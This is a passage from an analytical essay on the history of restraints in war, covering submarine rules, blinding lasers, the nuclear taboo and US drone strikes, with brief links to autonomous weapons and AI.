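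That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than a thousand passengers, 128 of them American. American protests led Germany to restrict its submarines later in the year. Condemnation did restrain Germany in this case, probably because the United States might join its enemies. Germany abandoned the restraint in January 1917, hoping that unrestricted submarine warfare would break the stalemate. The United States declared war in April.

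The outrage did not lead to a rule that submarine crews could follow. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others replied that the problem was how navies used them. Instead, the major powers wrote the old requirements into a naval treaty in 1930 and reaffirmed them in 1936. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a rule allowing submarines to attack only warships might have worked better, although navies would have had to give up one of the submarine's main uses.

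On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rules, and that evening a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*. Merchant ships now had radios and could report a submarine's position to British warships, so sparing them was even more dangerous. Germany loosened its restrictions within weeks. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because of unrestricted submarine warfare, but it ordered its own navy to wage such warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

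### Legro's explanation

Governments entered the Second World War wanting to limit the use of gas, the bombing of civilians and submarine attacks on merchant ships, but between the main powers only the limit on gas held. Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) uses this contrast to test whether strong norms restrain states better than weak ones. Measuring a norm's strength by whether states obeyed it would make the argument circular, so Legro uses three other criteria: how precisely the norm separates what is allowed from what is forbidden, how long it has lasted and stood up to challenges, and how widely governments endorse it.

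This measure works for bombing, since no treaty designed for aircraft was in force and governments disagreed about what one should cover. It fails for submarines, because those rules were detailed and both Britain and Germany had endorsed them three years before the war, yet they were the first to collapse. The case of gas is less clear. The ban was precise and many states had accepted it, but armies had broken it throughout the First World War and Italy had done so again in Ethiopia. Few people ranking the three norms in 1939 would have expected only the gas ban to survive.

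Legro thinks that military culture, meaning the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight a war, explains the pattern better. A service prepares for the methods that suit its culture and neglects the others. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) argues that culture also affects how a service responds to accidents. Officers treat an enemy accident as proof of escalation if it involves a method their service favours, but accept that it was an accident and play it down if they dislike the method.

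Legro's main example is the sinking of the *Athenia*, in which 112 people died. The submarine's captain, whom Legro calls Joseph Lemp, had orders to spare passenger ships. He claimed the liner was zigzagging without lights and he had taken it for an armed ship. Legro reports that the liner was lit and was not zigzagging, that the evening was clear, and that Lemp came close enough to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. There is also no sign that Lemp thought the ship had spotted him. Legro concludes that Lemp did what he had been trained to do. The German submarine service had built its doctrine around attacking trade and taught its crews never to miss an opportunity. It explained the legal restrictions to them only on the eve of war.

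The Royal Navy, by contrast, saw little value in using submarines against trade. Early in the war, one of its submarines let a German liner go despite strong reasons to sink it. By Legro's account, Britain kept the limits on submarine attacks until the spring of 1940, though Germany had largely dropped them against British shipping by October 1939.

The theory also fits the revised history of the bombing war. The Royal Air Force had invested heavily in long-range bombers. Its chief between the wars, Hugh Trenchard, held that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property, apparently without any evidence. The German air force had trained mainly to support armies. Britain was quicker than Germany to widen the air war between them, as Legro's theory predicts. Gas was not central to either country's war plans. German and Polish troops used gas in a few isolated cases in Poland,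 perhaps by accident or without authorisation, but nobody escalated.

This explanation has two problems. First, culture may just reflect interests. Britain had a powerful surface fleet and could blockade Germany without sinking merchant ships by submarine, whereas Germany had few other ways to cut off British trade. Legro replies that organisations often keep their habits after circumstances change, but it is difficult to separate culture from interests with only two countries and three kinds of warfare. Second, norms can shape culture, as the ban on gas probably did between the wars, so some of what Legro credits to culture may be a delayed effect of the ban.

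His results still suggest that the agreements governments sign are a poor guide to what their forces will do in a war. What those forces have bought and trained for is better evidence, and the same is likely true of AI.

### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and some people worried that a similar device could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution against blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. They argued that such weapons would break the existing rule against unnecessary suffering. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held a series of expert meetings.

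The campaign had little success at first because there were no victims. Many governments thought that blinding lasers were science fiction, and most of the rest saw no urgency. The campaigners turned to grafting, and tied their proposed ban to the older ban on gas. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*. It linked lasers to the soldiers whom gas had blinded in the First World War, whose suffering readers knew about even if they could not picture a laser attack.

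The comparison worked because the injuries were similar, and the campaigners did not have to show that lasers were like gas in any other way. They also argued that blindness was worse than most wounds because it was untreatable and did severe psychological damage. Three writers sympathetic to a ban pointed out in 1992 that many countries still executed criminals but none still blinded them as punishment.

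Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, and governments that had dismissed the danger as remote began to take it seriously. Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind had joined the campaign, and their lobbying had the most effect in the United States. The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but shortly before the next round of talks it reversed its position and cancelled its research programme. It insisted that the ban cover only intentional blinding, not accidental injuries from lasers built for other purposes.

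States adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It had 110 parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. The protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but armies may still use lasers to aim weapons or dazzle people temporarily. This exception made the ban easier to accept, but it also means an army could blind someone with a permitted laser and say it had not intended to. Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless count the ban among the clearest successes of arms control.

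### What early rules leave behind

Some scholars of international law argue that early rules are worth making even if they fail, because diplomats and lawyers build new rules out of old ones. On this view, people should judge a rule by whether it restrained anyone at the time and again, decades later, by what others built from it.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding bullets. In the 1890s, a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body, because the army's new rifle left small wounds that rarely killed at once. The British government pointed out that the bullet did not explode, but it had more trouble answering the charge that it had violated the spirit of the declaration. In 1899 the delegates at The Hague banned expanding bullets in language close to that of 1868. Many of them mainly wanted to take an advantage away from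 Britain, but Britain accepted the ban in 1907 because it worried about its reputation. Most armies have kept to the ban since.

Bombing offers weaker evidence that a failed rule can prove useful later. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it considered whether the atomic bombings had been legal. The 1977 protocol rests on the same distinction between military targets and civilians. But nobody can show that the protocol needed those earlier texts, since the destruction of so many cities was reason enough to write one. Bombing also killed hundreds of thousands of civilians between 1923 and 1977. And the argument has no time limit, so its supporters can always say that a failed rule may yet prove useful.

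States can also use old rules to excuse their attacks. Germany defended its gas attack at Ypres and its bombing of Warsaw with wording that diplomats had chosen before they knew how armies would use these weapons.

Critics often object that blinding lasers are a poor model because they were easy to give up. Governments broadly agreed that the lasers had limited value in battle, and no army depended on them. Sean Watts, in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, lists traits that make a weapon hard to regulate. According to Scharre and Lamberth, these include military effectiveness, wide deployment and wounds that field hospitals can treat. Blinding lasers had none of these traits in 1995. The protocol's effect is also unclear, because armies might have left the weapon alone anyway. Unlike the ban on gas, the protocol has never had to restrain a major power that badly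 wanted to use the weapon.

The objection is mostly right about lasers, but it doesn't show that states ban only useless weapons. Expanding bullets stop people more effectively than ordinary ones, which is why many police forces prefer them, yet armies mostly do without them. That may be because ordinary bullets work well enough. A weapon's military value can even lead countries to support a ban if they expect a rival to benefit more, as Britain did when it turned against bombing in 1907. But such support can disappear once the country catches up.

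An early ban therefore seems most likely to hold if armies have not yet built their plans around a weapon and have an acceptable substitute for it. Autonomous weapons do not fit that description well. The United States, which has opposed a ban on them in the UN talks in Geneva, regards them as indispensable for future wars. Its position is closer to that of France and Germany on aircraft in 1907 than to its own on lasers in 1995.

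## Nuclear weapons: non-use after 1945

Nobody tried to ban the atomic bomb before its first use, because very few people knew it existed. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, killing more than 100,000 people at once. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, although governments built about 125,000 over the next seventy years. Unlike blinding lasers, nuclear weapons were central to American defence plans, so their non-use is harder to explain.

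### A usable weapon

In 1945 the atomic bomb carried no particular stigma. As Tannenwald explains in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), most American leaders saw it as a continuation of the bombing they were already doing. The firebombing of Tokyo that March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. Officials had expected to use the bomb on Germany, and when Germany surrendered first, most of those who knew about the bomb assumed that Japan would be the target. In a poll shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans approved of its use. President Harry Truman first justified the attacks as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities. Two months later he began to argue that they had saved American lives, which became the standard defence.

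The war had left two precedents for how armed forces might treat the bomb. One was the bombing of cities. An early air force study concluded that the bomb was just an additional weapon and did not change the basic approach to strategic bombing, and the air force planned to drop it on enemy cities again. The other was gas, which the main powers had used in the First World War but held back in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, in which a group of atomic scientists proposed alternatives to bombing Japan, suggested that public disapproval might make the bomb as unusable as gas. American officials soon began to fear the comparison with gas. As news of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, tried to play down the evidence.

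On 10 August 1945, after seeing reports and photographs from Japan, Truman halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later put the bombs in the custody of a civilian agency because, he said, they killed women and children and were not military weapons. Yet he also began the build-up that made them the core of American defence.

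### Korea and the attempt to make the bomb ordinary

The Korean War was the first serious test of non-use. In November 1950, after China entered the war, Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to discuss it. American diplomats reported complaints from officials in developing countries that the United States was willing to use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans.

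The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had military reasons for not using nuclear weapons in Korea. They had too few bombs to spare any from the defence of Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But Tannenwald notices that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find suitable targets, while officers who opposed it did not, so reluctance may partly explain the lack of targets. There was at least one target, a dam on the Yalu River. The air force dropped the largest American conventional bomb on it and barely scratched it, and the air force chief of staff reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy it. Truman refused to use one, according to Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official.

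Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the bomb's separate status was a mistake. Dulles called it a "false distinction" and said they must somehow remove the taboo. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean peace talks failed. Under the plan, American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, also breaking the norm against gas, and then hit them with small nuclear weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the attack.

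The plan is evidence against a taboo in 1953, since leaders were weighing nuclear weapons much as they would any others. But Dulles also complained in private that the United States was spending vast sums on atomic weapons that world opinion kept it from using. He had little reason to invent this constraint, because he was talking to colleagues and wanted to get rid of it.

The Eisenhower administration tried for the next five years to make small nuclear weapons ordinary. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them as available for use like other munitions. From December 1954 NATO commanders could plan to use them promptly against a Soviet attack, even if the Soviet Union had not used nuclear weapons first. In March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet", as Schelling recounts in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing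 Sixty Years* (2005). Dulles made the same case in speeches and articles.

By 1958 Eisenhower's campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary had failed. He remarked that summer that world opinion was more powerful than even the new thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. The failure is surprising because American forces had written doctrine around small nuclear weapons and deployed large numbers of them in Europe, and such steps usually help make a weapon ordinary. But the campaign lacked another use of the weapons in war. Tannenwald points out that using them would have been the best way to challenge the emerging taboo, but the political consequences would already have been serious.

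### Vietnam, the Gulf and three effects of a norm

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects of norms. A regulative effect constrains people who might otherwise act, as it did Eisenhower and Dulles. A constitutive effect shapes the categories people think in and their sense of who they are. For example, officials came to see nuclear bombs as "weapons of mass destruction", different in kind from "conventional" bombs, and to believe that a civilised country would not use them. A permissive effect is a by-product of such categories, because other weapons look more acceptable when disapproval concentrates on one class.

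She tracks the norm over time by asking who had to justify their position. In 1945, it was the few officials who had doubts about using the bomb, but by the Vietnam War it was anyone who even wanted to study its use.

Vietnam is a hard test for her theory, because the United States accepted defeat by a country with no nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, and that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had played very little part in the decision not to use them. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which the government would consider using them. In early 1968 the American commander, General William Westmoreland, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for relieving the besieged base at Khe Sanh.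 Washington quickly shut the group down for fear of a leak.

Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, tried and failed to interest Washington in low-yield nuclear weapons for Vietnam. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. In one version, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that the taboo was on setting off a nuclear explosive in anger, regardless of its effects on the target.

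President Richard Nixon does not seem to have shared this feeling. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, prepared a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after large protests that October. Tannenwald concludes that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons constrained him. But the protesters did not know about the plan and were objecting to the war as a whole, so the protests are better evidence of war-weariness than of a nuclear taboo.

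By the 1991 Gulf War, top officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies had nearly a thousand of them aboard ships in the region, and Iraqi troops massed in the desert would have been a suitable target. Even so, President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 that he would not answer an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons. Some press reports suggested that nuclear weapons might sometimes kill fewer people on both sides than the conventional bombing needed for victory. Yet only the nuclear option seemed to need special justification, as we would expect from a permissive effect.

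Sceptics reply that the Gulf War coalition did not need nuclear weapons. Tannenwald agrees, but argues that it had good conventional alternatives partly because governments had come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable. This is plausible, but her theory is hard to refute if the taboo can explain both a lack of targets in Korea and good alternatives in the Gulf.

### What built the taboo

Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo against using nuclear weapons to a protest movement, which grew quickly after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Fallout from tests alarmed people most. By 1953, radioactive strontium had turned up in animal bones and milk products. Scientists and peace groups explained what radiation does to the body, and people began to think of the bomb as something like a chemical or biological weapon as well as an explosive. In the mid-1950s, American polls began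 to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended tests in 1958 and banned atmospheric tests in 1963.

The Soviet Union had a selfish reason to support a norm against nuclear weapons, since the United States relied on them more heavily and would be more constrained. Soviet diplomats regularly proposed a ban, and in 1950 a communist-led petition against the bomb quickly collected 500 million signatures. Western campaigners and many governments in Asia and Africa also wanted a ban, which made it harder for American officials to dismiss the Soviet efforts as propaganda.

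States without nuclear weapons worked against them mainly through the United Nations. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission put them in the same category as lethal chemical and biological weapons, a step that worked much like grafting. This was partly an accident, because the category drew on wording by Vannevar Bush, an American official who said he had been thinking mostly of biological weapons. From 1961 the non-aligned countries used their growing numbers to pass resolutions that equated nuclear use with crimes against humanity. The United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons in 1967, when it joined a nuclear-free zone in Latin America that Mexico had proposed.

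The norm against using nuclear weapons is a good counterexample to the view that powerful states write the rules of war to suit themselves, since the American government opposed the norm throughout the 1950s. But the timing was also lucky. Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed very differently or not at all.

### A tradition or a clear line

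Tannenwald chose wars in which the United States had no need to fear nuclear retaliation, so her comparison does little to explain why the superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other. She accepts that deterrence is a compelling explanation for this from the late 1950s onwards.

*Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) examines attacks by states without nuclear weapons on states that had them, such as China's attack in Korea and the Egyptian and Syrian offensives against Israel. The attackers apparently did not expect a nuclear response, perhaps because they were relying on a taboo or thought their aims were too limited to provoke nuclear retaliation.

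In later work Paul called non-use a tradition, meaning a practice that leaders keep up largely because they worry about their reputation and the precedent they would set by breaking it. The political scientist Scott Sagan takes a similar view. The difference between a tradition and a taboo would matter most after a violation. If one government breaks a tradition, others may feel free to do the same, but a taboo can survive repeated violations, as the one against incest has.

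American leaders seem to have begun worrying about precedent only after some years of non-use. Tannenwald finds little sign that they feared the consequences of showing that nuclear weapons were usable in the 1950s, and Schelling does not recall this fear as an important consideration in Korea. By 1964, President Lyndon Johnson was saying that no nation had used the weapon for "19 peril-filled years" and that using it now would be a political decision of the highest order. Stigma probably helped produce the early restraint, and the length of the record then became a reason to continue it.

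Schelling gives more importance to the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. By the end of the 1950s the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the line no longer marked a difference in destructive power. It survived because everyone recognised it, and once an army had used one small nuclear weapon, there would be no equally obvious place to stop.

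This explains some otherwise puzzling decisions. In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter did not go ahead with the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill with radiation and do less damage to buildings. Critics feared that commanders would be tempted to use it. In the same decade, Schelling recalls, American experts rejected a plan to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, and none of them thought it necessary to explain why. In the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs, which only made sense if a non-nuclear war was possible.

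Tannenwald replies that the line's origin also needs explaining. Dulles wanted to draw it between small nuclear weapons and very large ones, and campaigners and diplomats had to defeat him. The two accounts fit together fairly well because politics determined where the line went, and its simplicity then made it easier to keep. Nobody can hide a nuclear attack, which also makes the line easier to keep.

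### What surveys show

Most of this evidence comes from leaders' statements. *Atomic Aversion*, a 2013 survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested the public instead. The polling firm YouGov recruited five groups of about 150 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In one experiment, they read an invented news story about terrorists in Syria who had stolen Russian nuclear weapons. One group read that a nuclear strike and a conventional strike each had a 90% chance of destroying the terrorists' base. In other versions, the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed.

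Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that a taboo should make people fairly insensitive to the odds that a nuclear strike will work. But support for the strike rose sharply when it was more likely to work. Opponents mostly feared that other states would later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, a concern closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

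In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave Americans a choice more like Truman's. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes their scenario, in which Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can order an invasion likely to kill another 20,000 or try to end the war with an air strike. The strike came in three versions, and about 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear one that would kill two million Iranian civilians. Of those who supported the strike, 84% held Iran's leaders morally responsible, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

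Attitudes to Hiroshima would suggest far less support for using nuclear weapons. Approval of Truman's decision fell from 85% just after the war to 45% in 2015, as The National Interest reports in *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. When a poll also offered the option of demonstrating the bomb first, only 28.5% favoured what Truman did. Sagan attributes this gap to shallow support for sparing civilians, which gives way under the pressures of war. People may also find it easy to condemn an attack in a war that ended long ago.

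Later studies qualify these findings. Goddard and Larkin describe follow-up surveys that found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, although people everywhere preferred conventional weapons when these worked equally well, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran Sagan and Valentino's experiment with changes and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrain American opinion. Support also fell when respondents heard about the disadvantages of nuclear use, as they probably would in a real crisis. Sagan and Valentino's scenario did not include the opinion of the Joint Chiefs, and according to Washington Monthly, foreign policy experts would speak out as soon as anyone seriously suggested such a strike.

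Presidents decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they may be more inhibited than the members of the public who answer surveys. Reid Pauly found that the officials and experts who played Cold War war games worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with his view of nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and that using them was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable.

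This reply works for leaders like McNamara who held the taboo themselves. But on Tannenwald's account, Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon did not hold it and showed restraint because they expected outrage from others. A future president like them might look at these surveys and expect approval at home. Restraint would then depend on allies, advisers and foreign opinion.

### Would restraint have come without Hiroshima?

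The physicist Alvin Weinberg, whom Schelling quotes, believed the bombing of Hiroshima was fortunate in one respect, because its memory had become almost sacred. On this view, the world learned what nuclear weapons do to people when very few of these weapons existed. Truman seems to have recoiled from the bomb because he had used it. If he had not used it, the first nuclear attack might have come in Korea, or later in Europe with far larger weapons.

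The American public was not especially troubled by the bomb in the five years after Hiroshima. A mass movement against nuclear weapons came later, when people feared fallout from tests, and the tests might have frightened them even if no one had ever bombed a city. The Franck report had predicted public disapproval before anyone had seen what the bomb would do to Hiroshima. Hiroshima also served as a precedent for further use, as when Westmoreland cited it in his memoirs to explain why he had wanted to consider nuclear weapons at Khe Sanh.

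Schelling asks what would have happened if Truman had used the bomb again in Korea, and concludes that we do not know. Horror at the bomb might have returned even more strongly, or nuclear weapons might have come to look like a good way to end wars quickly.

The nuclear case alone cannot establish why leaders did not use the bomb after 1945. All the wars that historians can compare came after Hiroshima, so historians cannot tell from them how leaders would have behaved without it. Each decision not to use the bomb also added to the record that later leaders inherited, so the decisions are not independent. Other possible causes, such as deterrence and the slow spread of the weapons, were present over the same decades. Luck also played some part, most obviously in 1953, when China accepted terms before Eisenhower had to decide.

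### Nuclear threats since 2022

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage the United States and Europe from helping Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia has not used its own. This is consistent with a taboo, but Russian leaders may instead fear how NATO would respond or doubt that a nuclear strike would help them win.

In 2005 Tannenwald listed several developments that could weaken the taboo: the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, new military roles for them, reliance on nuclear threats, and small weapons that blur the line with conventional ones. At least two of these are well under way, given Russia's threats and the growing investment in accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that Goddard and Larkin point to. Such weapons may seem acceptable to people who object to nuclear weapons because they kill civilians, and a government could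 even cite the protection of civilians to justify using one, though greater accuracy should make no difference to people who object to anything nuclear. Meanwhile, 122 states have backed a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but the states that have them remain outside it.

Tannenwald judged that the taboo had ruled out almost every use of nuclear weapons except as a last resort, but that it was more fragile than, for example, the incest taboo. She thought it could survive an attack by terrorists or an isolated government if other states treated the attack as an aberration and did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Deliberate use by a major power would be much harder to contain. Everyone would know about it, and other states have few ways to isolate a powerful one, so even a limited strike could become a precedent.

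## Drone strikes on named individuals

American leaders kept to the limit on nuclear weapons for decades, even when they disliked it, but they narrowed a ban on assassination within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States then began using armed drones to kill suspected terrorists far from any battlefield. Dozens of states have since acquired armed drones, but far fewer have accepted the American reasons for using them this way.

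### The ban before 2001

Targeted killing means killing a person whom officials have chosen in advance, without asking a court. *Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018) traces the American rule against it to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s into abuses by intelligence agencies, including plots to kill foreign leaders. The committee wanted Congress to outlaw assassination. President Gerald Ford instead banned it by executive order in February 1976, and later presidents renewed the ban. The order did not define assassination, which left room to argue that killing a terrorist did not count.

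For 25 years officials mostly behaved as if the ban on assassination covered the targeted killing of militants. In the mid-1980s President Ronald Reagan approved a plan to use Lebanese teams against militants who had bombed American facilities, although CIA leaders thought it violated the ban. His administration dropped the plan after a prospective contractor set off an unapproved car bomb that killed 80 people. In 1998, after the bombing of two American embassies in Africa, President Bill Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. One senior CIA officer later said he would have refused an order to kill bin Laden directly.

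Banka and Quinn take these episodes as evidence of a strong norm. Trenta finds that by 1986 Reagan's officials had developed legal and political ways to kill terrorists, and even leaders of states that supported them, despite the ban. Both accounts may be right. Officials would not have needed legal and political arguments without a norm, but a later president who wanted those arguments could use them. Reagan's officials also doubted that the Lebanese plan would work, so the norm was not their only reason for holding back.

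The United States also criticised Israel, then the only country with a regular programme of targeted killing. Israel had begun killing members of Palestinian armed groups during the uprising that started in autumn 2000. Washington said little at first, then early in 2001 called the killings "unhelpful" to its efforts to reduce the violence, according to MERIP's *Israel, the US and Targeted Killings* (2003). By July its language was harsher. Al Bawaba's *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel* (2001) reports that a State Department spokesman called the policy "not right". The American ambassador, Martin Indyk, told Israeli television that these were "extrajudicial killings", according to Digital Journal. In the same week, the UN Secretary-General urged Israel to stop.

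Some of this criticism was more about diplomacy than principle, since Washington wanted calm between Israel and the Palestinians. When Israel resumed the killings after 11 September, the State Department resumed its criticism, according to the news agency JTA. By then President George W. Bush had secretly authorized the CIA to carry out similar killings.

### The first strikes

In 1999 an unarmed CIA drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike and he got away. The government then hurried to put missiles on the drones. A week before 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet still thought it would be "a terrible mistake" for his agency to fire them. On 15 September he proposed hunting al-Qaeda members anywhere in the world. Bush agreed, and later acknowledged this was a significant departure from two decades of American policy.

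The first American drone strike took place in Afghanistan in November 2001, during the war there, according to *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a survey by the British research and campaign group Drone Wars. The first away from a conventional battlefield came on 3 November 2002, when a CIA drone in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda member, and five other people. Gary Solis, who taught law at the US Military Academy, said that only months earlier, all Americans would have expressed abhorrence at such an attack.

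Yemen had agreed to claim the strike as its own, but the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, praised it on CNN and caused a diplomatic row. After that the administration refused to discuss the programme. The second strike outside a war zone took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2004. Pakistan's government claimed responsibility and dismissed talk of American involvement as "absolutely absurd".

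Because of the secrecy, outsiders had to count the strikes, and their totals disagree. The Los Angeles Times had confirmed at least 19 by early 2006, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2007). Another count, which leaves out conventional combat, lists nine before Bush's last year in office and 36 during it. The pace rose sharply under President Barack Obama. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, counted 128 strikes in 2010 and 563 in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen over his two terms, which ended in January 2017. The New America Foundation estimated that 353 strikes in Pakistan under Obama killed between 1,934 and 3,094 people, of whom 129 to 162 were probably civilians.

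Officials defended these strikes by citing the care they took over each name, but the practice spread to people whose identity the United States did not know. In "signature strikes", it attacked people because their behaviour looked suspicious. *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (Huelss, 2019) describes SKYNET, an American surveillance programme meant to help with targeted killing, which applied machine learning to data from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan. The programme flagged Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible al-Qaeda member because of travel and phone calls that were part of his reporting.

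### Self-defence without a deadline

The Bush administration kept the ban on assassination but argued that the country was at war with al-Qaeda, that the group's members were enemy combatants, and that killing them was self-defence. An official later called the self-defence exemption "a legal fabrication to save face" that left the ban formally in place. Germany gave the 1899 Hague declaration on gas a similarly narrow reading in 1915.

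The argument depends on what "imminent" means. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an attack that is about to happen, but not against one that is merely foreseeable. In its 2002 security strategy, the White House proposed adapting the idea of imminence to terrorism. The Justice Department later said in a memo that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, defended the change in 2011, arguing that terrorist groups do not give the warning signs that armies do. A government that waits for visible preparations may indeed wait too long. But if imminence has no time limit, a state could target people for belonging to a group rather than for what they are about to do, and could keep them on a list for years.

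Another claim, known as the "unwilling or unable" view, is that a state may attack an armed group on foreign soil if the government there will not or cannot stop the group. Obama made a version of this argument as a candidate in 2007, when he promised to act against terrorists in Pakistan if its president would not. Yemen and Pakistan had both given permission for strikes, and their consent would have been a simpler legal basis, but the United States could not cite it because both governments had insisted on secrecy.

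### Secrecy, leaks and speeches

Banka and Quinn argue that partial secrecy helped make the killings acceptable to Americans. In their account, a government first changes its policy in secret. It then refuses to comment when journalists report the results, later leaks flattering details, and finally admits the practice once people are used to it. Critics never get agreed facts or an official who has to answer their questions.

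Obama's first press secretary, Robert Gibbs, had instructions not even to acknowledge that the drone programme existed. Meanwhile, officials praised its precision to selected reporters. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, briefly defended the strikes in public in 2010. In September 2011, a Harvard audience laughed when Brennan said that if the CIA did have drones, it would surely use them with great care. Brennan openly admitted the strikes in April 2012, almost ten years after the Yemen strike, and Obama defended them in a speech in 2013. The administration published its own casualty figures in 2016. They were well below outside estimates, but few people reacted.

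By then most Americans approved. In a 2012 poll 83% supported Obama's policy, and in 2013 Gallup found that 65% favoured strikes on suspected terrorists abroad. Congress and the courts did not obstruct the programme. But Elliot Ackerman, a former CIA officer, recalled that most of his colleagues felt they were violating the assassination ban, whatever the lawyers said.

These polls do not show that secrecy produced the support. Drones put no American pilots at risk, and killing al-Qaeda members would probably have been popular anyway. Banka and Quinn do not claim that partial secrecy always works or that either president planned it. They mention that the Bush administration also relied on secrecy for torture but had more trouble winning acceptance for it. Their evidence still counts against the common view that a government has to argue openly for a new practice before people will accept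 it. Israel was silent for even longer, first admitting in July 2022 to drone strikes that Palestinians had reported since 2004.

### A new standard or a disputed one

Banka and Quinn focus on the American public. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, make a wider claim, in line with their theory that norms can grow out of practice. They argue that once some states had drones, those states began to see targeted killing as an acceptable use of force, and governments then stretched the law of self-defence to cover it. They conclude that states agree much less about the content of that law than they did a decade earlier.

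There is some evidence that governments have become more accepting of targeted killing. Most publicly condemned it before 2001. The United States criticised Israel for the practice, but later used what American officials privately admitted was Israel's legal argument. In 2001 the UN Secretary-General told Israel to stop. Ten years later his successor, Ban Ki-moon, said that "justice has been done" when American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Bin Laden was an exceptional target, though, and the raid was not a drone strike. *Not completely the new normal* (Jose, 2017) argues that his death gave the United States an opening to promote a norm of targeted killing, and that Human Rights Watch worked to prevent such a norm.

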